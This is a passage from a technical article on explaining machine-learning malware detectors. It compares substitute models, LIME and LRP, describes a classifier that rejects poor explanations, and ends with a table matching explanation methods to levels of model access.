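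For people without access to the model's weights, Warnecke and colleagues recommend LIME or a substitute model trained on files that the original detector has labelled. They tested substitutes for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, training networks with one, two and three hidden layers (the originals have two). They then used LRP to explain the substitutes and the originals, and compared the ten highest-ranked features.

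The substitutes shared about 70% of their top ten features with the original on Drebin+ and about 55% on Mimicus+. An auditor who reads a substitute's top ten can therefore expect about three features to be missing from the original's list for Drebin+ and four or five for Mimicus+. Two runs of LIME overlap even less, sharing only 48% of their top ten on Drebin+ and 45% on Mimicus+.

The Drebin+ substitutes agreed with each other at about 85%, more than they agreed with the original. An auditor who trains several substitutes can't treat their agreement as confirmation, because they can all share the same error. They learn from the same labels, which don't determine how the score varies between the labelled files. A substitute can therefore produce a full explanation for a benign app even if the original detector's score doesn't depend on anything in the app. The experiment doesn't separate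 benign from malicious files, so it is unclear whether the overlap holds for benign files, where black-box methods most need replacing.

Warnecke and colleagues assume unlimited queries, but a substitute model may need fewer than LIME. Labelling as many apps as Drebin+ was trained on takes about 97,000 queries, the same number LIME needs to explain 194 apps with 500 perturbations each. After that, further explanations need no queries, though the auditor needs a suitable collection of files.

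### Rejecting poor explanations

Some explanations will fail after deployment whatever the method, so the software needs a way to select which ones to show. A fixed rule is enough to filter out missing, constant and empty vectors, but not noise.

Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, trained a classifier called REX to judge whether an explanation is good enough to show. REX takes the relevance vector and measures of its faithfulness and stability as input, and learns from examples that people or programs have labelled as good or poor. If a new explanation's quality score falls below a threshold, REX withholds both the explanation and the prediction and passes the case to a person.

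On two medical datasets and three standard benchmarks, the probability that REX scored a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen poor one ranged from 0.67 to 0.99. Random guessing would give 0.5. These results somewhat overstate REX's performance, because the labels depended partly on the same faithfulness and stability measures that REX received as input.

In a harder test, real users rated explanations for 1,050 predictions of whether a football shot would score, with five ratings for each. REX scored only 0.64. The model's confidence in its prediction scored 0.46, no better than guessing. On one of the medical datasets it scored just 0.24, which means that more confident predictions there tended to have poorer explanations. A security tool therefore shouldn't treat a confident verdict as a sign of a good explanation.

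Stradiotti and colleagues didn't test any security data, and two parts of their design need to change for security use. Withholding a prediction is reasonable when a doctor will decide anyway, but a detector that suppresses alarms it can't explain would give attackers a way to avoid detection. The detector should deliver the alarm and withhold only the explanation. Training on user ratings is also risky, since analysts may prefer explanations that match their expectations, as the malware expert in the study by Bhusal and colleagues did.

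A team can start with simple rules and add the learned classifier once it has enough rated explanations. For example, the tool could show a ranking only if both classes appeared among the perturbations and most of the top ten recurred in a second run. Otherwise, it would display "no reliable explanation found", with the number of perturbations and how many switched the label. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold according to how many cases people have time to handle, which would also suit a busy security centre.

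### Choosing a method

Warnecke and colleagues base their recommendation only on access to the model. The table below also separates alarms from cleared files, because black-box methods fail on them at very different rates. The choices for cleared files and the fallbacks follow from the arguments above, and no experiment has compared them directly.

| Access | Task | Method | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
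| Weights | Explain an alarm | Integrated Gradients or LRP, on the score before the sigmoid | Deliver the alarm without an explanation |
| Weights | Review a cleared file | Integrated Gradients, with an all-zero baseline and a flagged file as a second baseline | Search for the smallest addition that changes the verdict |
| Scores only | Explain an alarm | LIME on the scores, run at least twice | More perturbations up to a fixed limit, then "no reliable explanation found" |
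| Scores only | Review a cleared file | KernelSHAP with a background of flagged files | Substitute model with LRP |
| Labels only | Explain an alarm | LIME, run at least twice | Substitute model with LRP |
| Labels only | Review a cleared file | Substitute model with LRP, checked by querying the original | Expert analysis of the file |
| Any | Block traffic automatically | The method for alarms above, if its explanation passes every check | An approved default response or a human decision |
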